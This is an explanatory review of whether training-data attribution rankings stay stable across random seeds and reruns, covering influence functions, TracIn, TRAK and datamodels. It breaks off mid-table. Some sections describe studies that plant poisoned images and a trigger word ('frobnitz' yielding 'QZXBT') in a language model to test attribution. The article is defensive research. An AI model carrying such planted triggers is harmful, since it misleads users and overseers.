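# Are training-data explanations of model behavior stable across seeds and reruns?

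## What does a training-data explanation claim?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behavior back to the data it learned from. Given one thing a trained model did, such as misreading a photograph or giving dangerous advice, an attribution method scores every training example by how much it contributed to that behavior. The highest-scoring examples serve as the explanation. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that include choosing better training data, tracing facts to their origin and defending against poisoned data.

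Most of these uses treat the ranking as a fact about the data, but training is partly random. A second run on the same data gives a somewhat different model, for which the same method may rank different examples highest.

### From data to a trained model

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's output on an example is from the desired output. For a language model, the usual loss is low when the model gave high probability to the word that came next.

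The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight. Each entry tells how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, so moving every weight a small step against its entry lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent does this over and over, with one example or a small batch of examples at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $z$ is the training example, $L$ is its loss, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Developers of large generative models mostly use refinements of this rule that rescale the steps.

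Because the gradient depends on the current weights, the same example can push the model one way at step 100 and another way at step 10,000. An example's effect therefore depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples, which training programs normally set with a random number generator. The seed is the number that determines the generator's output. The training recipe is the data, architecture and settings. A rerun is another training run with the same recipe, and a same-seed rerun also uses the same seed.

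For some simple models, none of this affects the final model. The loss of a regularized logistic regression is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, so any run that goes on long enough reaches the same lowest point. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, and the starting point and route determine which one a run ends up in.

### The counterfactual behind a score

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked what a model would predict if one example had been missing from its training data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give a small example that uses a straight line rather than a neural network. Four chairs weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair is about 95 cm tall. Without the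 3 kg chair, the refitted line predicts 100 cm. The 3 kg chair's influence on the prediction is therefore about 5 cm, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer.

Leave-one-out retraining carries the idea over to larger models. Train on everything, train again without example $z_i$, and compare the loss on the test case $z$:

$$\text{influence}(z_i, z) = L(z; \theta_{\setminus i}) - L(z; \theta)$$

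Influence is the change in a measured behavior caused by removing or down-weighting a training example or a group of examples. For instance, if the loss is 0.30 with an example and 0.34 without it, the influence is +0.04, which means the example helped; a negative value would mean it hurt. Papers differ on the sign convention and on the behavior they measure, which need not be a loss.

The influence of a group of training examples is not always the sum of its members' individual influences. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of data sets with copies or near copies, where deleting one copy is likely to change nothing even when the copies together matter a great deal. A leave-one-out influence of zero is therefore weak evidence that a kind of data was harmless.

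For a neural network, influence also depends on which two training runs the subtraction compares. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's definition gives both runs the same initial weights. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) instead treats both losses as random quantities, which makes leave-one-out influence itself noisy. A claim of influence can therefore be about how one trained model would have differed with all randomness held fixed (single-model attribution), or about how the distribution of possible trained models would change (distributional attribution). It is not always clear which of the two a published ranking measures.

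### Estimating influence

Leave-one-out retraining for every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, would take 50,000 extra training runs, so researchers use estimators instead. Nearly all of them compare gradients. If learning a training example and learning the test case would move the weights in similar directions, the example probably helped the model on that test case.

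Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took over from robust statistics, start from a tiny change instead of a full removal. Give one example slightly more weight in the total loss, and the lowest point of that loss shifts slightly. Calculus gives the shift. Removing the example is the same as lowering its weight by $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and so

$$\text{influence}(z_i, z) \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

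The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. An example scores high when its gradient aligns with the test case's gradient along directions where that curvature is low. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a run that reached the minimum. For logistic regression on MNIST handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, they removed a point and continued training from the trained weights, so they did not test the predictions against retraining from a new random initialization. For networks in general, users have to add a damping constant to $H$ before inverting it, and Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in that constant changed the scores a lot.

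TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, keeps accounts during training. In its ideal form it credits each example with every drop in test loss that occurred at the steps using that example, and the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total drop over the run. The practical version works from a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z) = \sum_{k} \eta_k\, \nabla L(z_i,\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

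Each term estimates how a training step on $z_i$ at checkpoint $k$ would have changed the test loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a positive product means the step reduces the loss. TracIn divides the change in test loss over a run among the training examples, whereas leave-one-out influence concerns what would have happened without a given example.

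The gradient dot product keeps a single checkpoint, normally the final one, and drops the learning rate. Gradient cosine also divides out the lengths of the two gradients:

$$\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

The intuition comes from *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which defines two inputs as similar when an extra training step for one would also change the output for the other. That paper uses gradients of the network's output, while attribution work mostly uses gradients of the loss. The cosine is useful in practice because it prevents an unusual example with a very large gradient from topping every list by size alone.

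TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network by something simpler for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists. Near its final weights, a network behaves roughly like a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's own gradients. TRAK compresses those gradients with a random projection to some thousands of numbers, written $\phi$, and computes

$$\text{TRAK}(z_i, z) = \phi(z)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

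where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on $z_i$. An example that the model already gets right with confidence therefore counts for little. The full method averages the ingredients over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and then sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues give a telling reason for the averaging: differences in behavior that come from the seed cannot, by definition, have an explanation in the training data.

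Linear datamodels do without gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets $S'$ of the data, recorded how each behaved on a test case, and fitted a regression with one coefficient per training example:

$$f(z; S') \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score for example $i$, roughly how much the behavior shifts on average when that example is in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which was feasible because each model took about 17 seconds to train. Training that many large language models is infeasible. They stress that their scores describe the whole class of models a training recipe produces, not any specific model in it.

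### What can differ between two runs

Changing the seed usually changes both the initial weights and the data order, including which examples share a batch and so move the weights jointly. In the many recipes that use dropout, it usually also changes which random parts of the network are switched off at each step. Experimenters have to separate these effects. Karthikeyan and Søgaard isolate the initial weights by holding everything else fixed, including data order. Nguyen and colleagues instead vary the data order, training from the same initial weights with ten different shuffles.

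Even a same-seed rerun may not reproduce a model exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. Deng and colleagues therefore list floating-point precision as a source of randomness, along with initialization, batch sampling and dropout. *LODESTAR* (2026), a paper on question answering, reports a system that averaged 0.5343 over five datasets, and 0.5333 after a second training run on the same file. Rounding was only part of the cause, because the training also sampled answers from the model and spread work over several devices. Changing the seed that ordered the training questions moved the average about five times as much (a standard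 deviation of 0.0054). These are differences in test performance, and a ranking of training examples could change more or less than that.

Batch size and architecture are part of the training recipe, so changing them goes beyond a rerun. Researchers still vary them. An explanation that holds for only one batch size is hard to present as an explanation in terms of the data.

Attribution methods also add randomness, so running one twice on the same trained model can produce different lists. TRAK uses a random projection, and some approximations of the Hessian use random samples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this method noise from training noise and notes that it is common to compute the scores several times and average them.

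### Measuring agreement between lists

Suppose six training examples, A to F, receive these scores in two runs:

| Example | Run one | Run two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 |
| F | −1 | −1 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line. Here it is 0.97, because the large gap between the top three and the bottom three dominates. Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, discards the scores and compares only positions. With no ties it equals

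$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places example $i$ moved. A and C each moved two places, so the sum is 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored examples that two runs have in common. Here it is 100% for k = 3 but zero for k = 1, because A scores highest in run one and C scores highest in run two. The runs may agree enough for someone who wants to know which cluster of data to inspect, but they give different answers about which document caused the behavior. A correlation coefficient can't show which answer is right.

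The problem gets worse as the training set grows. In a set of 50,000 examples, reversing the order of the top ten leaves the rank correlation at 1 to ten decimal places. The correlation can also be low even when the same few examples top every run, because the many examples with near-zero scores change order between runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard therefore report the overlap of the top tenth alongside both correlations, since people mostly care about the highly influential examples. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth by chance, so 10% is the baseline for this measure.

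*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which two measures of stability differ, though its seeds changed only the choice of evaluation prompts, not the training. The analysis fitted weights for 75 features on different draws of 2,000 prompts. The weight vectors were similar overall, with cosine similarities around 0.8, but pairs of draws shared between two and four of their five most heavily weighted features.

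The coefficient of variation for a single example is the standard deviation of its score across runs divided by its mean score. A's two scores have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so its coefficient is 0.16. The measure suits large, steady scores, but it can become very large when the mean is near zero, and it is undefined for E, whose mean is exactly zero.

### Measuring accuracy

None of those figures tells whether a list is right. For that, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and record the behavior $f$ on the test case. Then add up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in each subset as a forecast of that behavior. The LDS is the rank correlation between outcomes and forecasts:

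$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A perfect forecast of the order gets an LDS of 1, and a useless one gets 0. The LDS uses Spearman's formula, but it ranks retrained models rather than training examples. It also compares scores with outcomes, whereas the agreement measures compare scores with other scores.

In the six-example case, run one's scores add up to 20 for the subset A, B, D and 18 for the subset B, C, D. In run two, the totals are 18 and 20. Swapping A and C leaves the same three examples at the top but reverses the predicted order of the two subsets, which can be tested by retraining.

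Seeds also affect the check, because the retrained models are random. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five models on every subset, and averaged the five before computing the correlation. The resulting LDS measures how well the scores predict the average run of a recipe, which may not be what the user of one particular model wants to know. Any randomness left after averaging limits how high the LDS can be. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, reached an LDS of only about 0.21 on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and attributed this partly to this irreducible error and partly to the limits of current estimators.

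Much higher values are possible over short stretches of training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested a method that follows influence along the training trajectory of an 86-million-parameter model. Short windows with large batches gave an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99. A 400-step window gave −0.08. Over the full run of about 30,000 steps, two seeds gave 0.217 and 0.168, which are indistinguishable from chance with only 12 subsets per seed. Two lists can predict equally badly and have nothing in common, so the similar scores are not evidence that the two seeds produced similar lists.

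### Repeatability, agreement between methods, and accuracy

Calling an explanation stable could mean that reruns give the same list (repeatability), that different methods give the same list for the same model (agreement between methods), or that the list correctly predicts what retraining does (accuracy). An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a rule that scored every document by its length would return an identical ranking after every rerun but would be useless for explaining what the model learned from those documents.

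Repeatability is also different from agreement between methods. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces models for tabular data to their synthetic training tasks, compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints and found stability scores of 0.85 for influence estimates and 0.80 for TracIn. The paper notes that the two methods can each be reproducible and still disagree about which tasks deserve the credit, because they define influence differently. This is to be expected, since influence estimates approximate the effect of removing training data, while TracIn divides up a drop in loss.

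A training-data explanation can be accurate without being repeatable across runs. If two runs produce models that depend on different examples, accurate lists of the influential examples should differ, and a method that returned the same list for both would be wrong about at least one of them. Disagreement between reruns can therefore mean that the estimator is poor or that the effect it estimates changed between runs, and a low rank correlation between the lists isn't enough to tell which.

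## How much do the scores change when only the seed or data order changes?

The scores change much more with some attribution methods than with others. For one small image classifier, the rank correlation between the scores from two runs was about 0 for some methods and above 0.9 for others. Fewer studies have measured this for language models, and several of those describe the agreement between runs without giving a number.

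### Early measurements on small image classifiers

The oldest detailed figures are from 2021 and come from networks that are tiny by today's standards. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 1,000 MNIST images, and another to tell the letters A and B apart using about 800 images from CoMNIST, a similar dataset. Both tasks are easy, and the classifiers got 95 to 100% of test images right.

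They then changed the initial weights, the data order or the batch size, and kept everything else the same. For each kind of change, they trained four models, scored every training image for each of 200 test images, and averaged the agreement over the six pairs of models. Besides leave-one-out retraining and the gradient methods, they tested representer points. This method multiplies the similarity between the training and test images in the network's last hidden layer by how sensitive the training image's loss is to the network's output.

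The table gives the rank correlation and the top-tenth overlap on MNIST. The chance level for the overlap is about 10%.

| Method | New initial weights | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.04, 19% | 0.05, 17% | 0.12, 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.01, 26% | 0.07, 33% | 0.01, 30% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69, 55% | 0.43, 19% | not tested |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83, 56% | 0.95, 79% | 0.94, 75% |
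| Representer points | 0.91, 62% | 0.98, 84% | 0.98, 80% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66, 59% | 0.77, 82% | 0.70, 76% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87, 55% | 0.96, 71% | 0.95, 72% |

For leave-one-out and influence functions, an image's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive, which is fair for those two but seems too strong for the methods in the lower half of the table. Checkpoint TracIn and representer points preserve most of the order. Still, the highest-scored images can change a lot even when the correlation is 0.83. With new initial weights, checkpoint TracIn replaced about 44 of the top 100.

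Influence functions have a rank correlation near 0, but their top-tenth overlap is about three times that expected by chance. This could happen if some unusual images get large scores in every run but the sign of those scores changes from run to run. On CoMNIST, gradient cosine had a rank correlation of 0.82 under new initial weights, but only 35% of the top tenth stayed the same.

For most of the gradient methods, a new data order changed the scores less than new initial weights did. The exception is the version of TracIn that follows every training step. The score it gives an image depends on when that image appeared in training, and reordering the data cut the overlap in its top-scoring tenth to 19%. The checkpoint version scores every image at the same checkpoints, so the order matters less.

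The leave-one-out row is the most troubling because researchers commonly use leave-one-out retraining to judge the other methods. Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that it cannot serve as a gold standard for neural networks. But removing one of 1,000 easy images may have little effect, in which case the measured differences are mostly noise. Nguyen, Seo and Oh later tested this possibility statistically.

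### What averaging over runs fixed

To make the scores more stable, Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged each one over many models with different initial weights and data orders. They tested this by training two separate sets of 20 models and comparing the sets' average scores. On MNIST, the top-tenth overlap for checkpoint TracIn rose from 62% between single models to 82% between averages. The overlap rose from 68% to 93% for representer points and from 62% to 89% for gradient cosine.

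Averaging did much less for the two least repeatable methods. The rank correlation for leave-one-out went from 0.05 to 0.13 on MNIST and stayed at about 0 on CoMNIST. For influence functions, it stayed at about 0 on both. The every-step version of TracIn's rank correlation on MNIST rose from 0.49 to 0.71, but its top-tenth overlap fell slightly, from 22% to 19%.

Averaged scores are also a form of distributional attribution, so they may not fit the one model that misbehaved.

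### Repeatable methods and poisoned data

Karthikeyan and Søgaard rejected leave-one-out as a standard, so they needed another way to judge the scores. They added a small mark to 100 of the training 0s and relabeled those images as 1s. Networks trained on this data learn to classify marked 0s as 1s. When a network makes this error on a test image, the relabeled training images are the known cause, so a good method should score them above the clean training images.

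With results averaged over 20 models, every method passed this test on MNIST, but only gradient cosine and the two versions of TracIn passed on CoMNIST. Karthikeyan and Søgaard write that the methods least sensitive to the seed, which they list as representer points and the two gradient comparisons, were also the worst at this task. Their results support that for representer points and the gradient dot product, which failed on CoMNIST, but not for gradient cosine, which found the poison in both datasets. Every-step TracIn also found it in both, although its scores were among the less repeatable.

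So a method's repeatability was a poor guide to whether it would find the poisoned images. This does not show that repeatable methods tend to be bad, since the test covered one kind of attack on two small datasets. It also compared the average score of the poisoned images with that of the clean ones, which is easier than identifying individual poisoned images.

### Why accuracy benchmarks can miss the problem

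Most work on attribution reports the accuracy of the scores, with error bars over seeds. Small error bars mean that accuracy varies little between seeds, but readers can easily mistake them for evidence that the lists of influential training examples are stable.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark library *dattri*, trained the models to be explained with five different seeds and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) each time against the same set of retrained models. They tested a small network on MNIST and a larger one that distinguishes cats from dogs. The LDS barely changed across seeds, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero. Their error bars show the standard error of the mean, which for five seeds is less than half the standard deviation between individual seeds.

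Even a perfectly constant LDS would leave the question open. Suppose that each run's scores equal the true effects plus some noise, and that the noise is independent between runs. If every run's scores correlate with the truth at $r$, then two runs' scores correlate with each other at only

$$r \times r = r^2$$

If $r = 0.3$ in every run and the noise is independent, accuracy stays the same, but any two lists correlate at only 0.09. If the noise isn't independent, agreement can be higher or lower. Two lists can correlate negatively with each other if each correlates with the truth at less than about 0.71. The LDS is usually averaged over hundreds of test cases, which hides further differences between runs, because one run may do well on the cases where another does badly.

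The same thing can happen with other accuracy measures. *DataDignity* (2026), which attributes language-model outputs to source documents, reports Recall@10, the share of cases in which the right document is among the ten highest-scored. Its standard deviation over three seeds was typically below 1.5 percentage points. Only the scoring model was retrained for each seed, so the figures don't measure how much the results would vary if the language models were retrained. Recall@10 also stays the same if the right document remains in the top ten, even if the other nine change. Such changes matter more to someone who plans to treat all ten documents as the explanation than to someone who wants to find a known source.

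### Language-model pretraining

Direct comparisons for language models are more recent. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a measure of influence whose scores varied less over three training seeds than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data. Their average coefficient of variation was 64% lower. This figure is relative, and it doesn't show how many of the top examples changed.

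*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used influence functions to explain one component of a model at a time. It focused on induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". In small Pythia models, the highest-scored training texts were full of repetition, such as LaTeX and XML code. The paper calls the top rankings "highly consistent" across seeds, which is plausible because a great many texts contain repetition and any model has to learn to copy. But it shows the overlap in a chart without discussing the values, and it describes the seeds only as incidental randomness in the pipeline. That could mean new training runs or just new runs of the attribution method, so the result is weak evidence about retraining.

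*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses the PolyPythias, a public set of Pythia models that other researchers had pretrained repeatedly with different seeds. At 160 million parameters, the set includes runs that differ only in initial weights and runs that differ only in data order, so the two effects can be separated.

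Nishida and colleagues' score measures how far a training step on an example moves the weights toward the point where that run eventually ended, so it doesn't concern any particular behavior. At each stage of training, they scored 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas and recorded which subjects dominated the top and bottom 5%. Runs that differed only in initial weights gave very similar curves over time. Changing the data order also preserved the overall pattern, but one of the three runs strayed somewhat further from the others. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found the opposite for most gradient methods, although the two scores measure such different things that the contrast may not mean much.

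One run of a larger model, with 410 million parameters, was the clear exception. Its loss spiked during training, it performed badly, and its curves looked quite different from those of the other two runs at that size.

These comparisons are between subject areas, and Nishida and colleagues give no correlations between seeds. Science texts can score low early in training in two runs even if the lowest-scoring science texts are entirely different in each. The result is encouraging for someone choosing a mix of subjects, but it is little evidence of whether a particular document would be identified as a cause again after a rerun.

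### Individual tasks and groups of tasks

*From Behavior to Provenance* (October 2026) has the most quotable recent figures. It studied a small tabular foundation model, a network that learns from thousands of artificial tables how to classify the rows of a new one. The training data was 5,000 synthetic tasks, and the behavior to explain was the model's average ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

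The first two columns below give the mean rank correlation between pairs of rankings. The last column shows how much further the ROC-AUC fell after retraining without the top tenth of tasks than after retraining without random tasks.

| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by origin | Extra drop in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.002 |
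| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.005 |

Seed correlations found for harmful fine-tuning data are in a similar range, 0.75 to 0.85. But the tabular study reports one average across "seed and checkpoint variants", so its figures aren't pure seed correlations, and it doesn't give the number of seeds. Comparing checkpoints can make a ranking look very stable. When Nishida and colleagues measured progress toward a checkpoint just before the end of a run instead of toward the final model, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.997, but this fell to −0.17 with a checkpoint from about halfway through. Depending on which checkpoints the tabular study compared, agreement between fresh training runs could be noticeably lower than 0.85. The tabular study's introduction also gives slightly different stability figures, 0.82 for individual tasks and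 0.86 for groups, without explaining the difference.

The program that generated the tasks recorded the features it gave each one, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut, so the study could group tasks by feature. The study combined the scores within each group, adjusted for how common the feature was, and compared the rankings of features. Agreement improved for every method, by 0.02 to 0.06.

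That is a small gain. If each task's score varied independently from run to run, combining many tasks should have cancelled most of the variation. Either the scores of tasks in the same group rose and fell together, or the groups' combined scores were so close that a little noise reordered them.

In this study, unlike in the 2021 poison test, the most repeatable method was also the most accurate, and the least repeatable one did worse than random removal. But the study compared only four methods on one model, and the differences in ROC-AUC were small. Results from random removals of 5% of the tasks had a standard deviation of 0.004, which is larger than the advantage of TracIn or TRAK over random removal at 10%.

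The jump for influence functions, from about 0 in 2021 to 0.85 in the tabular study, may partly reflect differences in method. The tabular study explained an average over 22 datasets and scored whole tasks, while the earlier study explained the loss on a single image and scored single training images. Both kinds of averaging remove noise. The tabular study also approximated the inverse Hessian, whereas Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed it exactly with a damping constant. I expect the averaging to matter most, but neither study varied these choices one at a time.

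### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, and a reward determines which of them training reinforces. A run with another seed therefore has different examples, so researchers can't rank the same set in both runs. They can only compare the conclusions they would draw from each run.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used three seeds to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced this planted behavior, and a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning strengthened it. The model learned the behavior with every seed, but how reliably it did so varied widely. The three trained models produced "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

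The test measured whether gradient similarity ranked responses with the planted word above other responses to the same prompt, after adjusting for each response's fluency under the model. A score of 0.5 is chance. The three seeds gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. Ranking by gradient length alone, which uses no information about the planted behavior, gave 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. Someone who had only the first run would conclude that the gradient's direction was useless and its length informative, while someone who had only the second might conclude the opposite.

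Some of this variation did not come from training. Nautiyal scored newly generated responses because the training logs hadn't kept the original text. When the second model generated another batch, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. Nautiyal concludes that sampling alone can change the conclusion, and that two batches per model are too few to tell how much the training seed adds. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the gap in influence scores between differently labeled examples changed sign across draws of evaluation prompts, ranging from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

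Other results from Nautiyal did repeat. On all three seeds, attribution identified the training steps that contained rewarded rollouts with a precision of 0.38 to 0.42, compared with about 0.09 by chance. But gradient length, computed without any target, did about as well. The methods were detecting which steps had changed the weights at all, which explains almost nothing about the behavior.

Removing whole groups of data gave more useful agreement across seeds. In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal retrained without the rollouts that had received the bonus. The frequency of the planted behavior fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. The size of the effect varied more than twofold, but its direction was the same on every seed. These runs predate some of Nautiyal's checks on whether each run had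 started afresh, so they deserve a little less weight than the later ones.

### How many runs an average needs

Attribution studies rarely use more than five seeds. Studies of training-example difficulty have used more, and their results help show what averaging over runs can achieve. Difficulty scores rate a training example without reference to any test case or behavior, so they aren't attributions, but like attributions they come from trained networks and change with the seed.

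Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, analyzed two such scores for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, using eight seeds. EL2N is the size of the network's error on an image early in training. Dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability of the correct label fluctuates during training. They measured reliability, the share of the variance between examples that would reappear with a new seed. A single run had a reliability of 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for dynamic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.55 and 0.79.

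If one run has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ runs has reliability

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

Averaging four runs would thus raise EL2N's reliability from 0.58 to 0.85, about what dynamic uncertainty reaches in one run. By the same formula, averaging helps much less when scores start near zero. At a single-run reliability of 0.01, averaging 20 runs gives only 0.17, and reaching 0.8 takes about 400 runs. That would explain why averaging 20 models didn't help Karthikeyan and Søgaard's influence functions. It did help their better methods, but by less than the formula predicts. For checkpoint TracIn on MNIST, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.94, while the formula gives 0.99.

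Li and Ni also found that the errors of the two difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. Each run has quirks that affect both scores. Two attribution methods applied to the same trained model could agree for the same reason, and part of that agreement would disappear if each method were applied to a model from a separate run.

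## Is the noise in the estimate or in the effect itself?

The noise is in both, and which source is larger depends largely on how much training data the attribution covers. Removing a single training example usually changes a model less than a new seed does, so reruns can disagree even when researchers measure influence by retraining. Removing a large share of the data has a much bigger effect, and the attribution method can then be the main source of error.

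### Splitting the error

Let $f(S,\xi)$ be the behavior of a model trained on data $S$ with seed $\xi$, such as its loss on one test case. Let $F(S)$ be the average of that behavior over all seeds, and let $g(S)$ be any prediction that uses only the data. The prediction error has two parts:

$$f(S,\xi) - g(S) = \big(f(S,\xi) - F(S)\big) + \big(F(S) - g(S)\big)$$

The first bracket is the luck of the seed, and the second is the mistake about the average. Squaring the sum gives a cross term, but it averages to zero over seeds, because the second bracket is the same for every seed and the first averages to zero. This leaves

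$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(S,\xi) - g(S))^2\big] = \underbrace{(F(S)-g(S))^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\xi\, f(S,\xi)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The names come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which points out that the second term is the same for every attribution method. No function of the data can predict this term, because it is the amount by which two runs on identical data differ.

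Suppose a model's test loss averages 0.30 with a certain training example and 0.31 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. For a model trained without the example, someone who knows the effect exactly will predict 0.31 and typically be off by 0.050, while someone who ignores the example and predicts 0.30 will typically be off by 0.051.

When the scores come from a trained model with its own seed, the reducible error also has two parts. The random part shrinks when researchers average scores over several models. The systematic part is the same in every run, so it makes reruns agree on a wrong answer.

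### How much of the variation comes from the seed

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* measured how much the seed matters when half of the training data is missing. The study drew 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 and trained an image classifier on each half with 40 seeds, for a total of 12,000 runs. It also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and GPT-2 to predict Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), with 400 random halves and 20 seeds each.

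The noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between halves after averaging over seeds. If each half gets $R$ training runs, even a perfect forecast of the average behavior has a Pearson correlation with the observed behavior of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The table gives the median ratio over test cases and what follows from it.

| Task | Noise-to-signal ratio | Share of single-run variance due to the seed | Best correlation, one run per half | Best correlation, five runs per half |
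|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 3.43 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, fine-tuning | 0.19 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuning | 0.39 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which probably explains much of the difference. In the GPT-2 runs, the seed changed only the data order and dropout.

These ceilings help separate training noise from the errors of an attribution method. On WikiText-2, influence functions with an approximate Hessian, averaged over ten models, reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.464 with five runs per half. The LDS uses rank correlation, which differed from Pearson correlation by at most about 0.02 in the study's tests. A perfect method would have scored about 0.96, so training noise explains very little of the shortfall, most of which must come from the influence scores or from the assumption that the effects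 of individual examples add up. On CIFAR-10 with one run per half, 0.464 would have been almost the best possible score.

### Testing the influence of single images

Most attribution is about individual examples rather than half of the training data. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the influence of single images can be distinguished from the noise of training. They treated a trained model as a random draw from a posterior distribution, the spread of models that training could produce from the same data. Leave-one-out influence, written $\tau$, is then also random, because it compares two such draws.

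They trained ten models on all the data and, for each image, ten more without it, keeping the weights from the last five epochs (passes through the data) of every run. This gave $T = 50$ losses with the image and 50 without it, and $T^2 = 2{,}500$ differences between them. To make this much retraining feasible, they used only 150 training images of three MNIST digits, and 500 from CIFAR-10. Their small convolutional network classified about 97% of test images correctly on MNIST but only 38% on CIFAR-10.

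For each pair of a training image and a test image, they divided the average difference by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar\tau}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)/T^2}}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the image has no influence. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the scores of several attribution methods. The table gives the mean p-values over all pairs.

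| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
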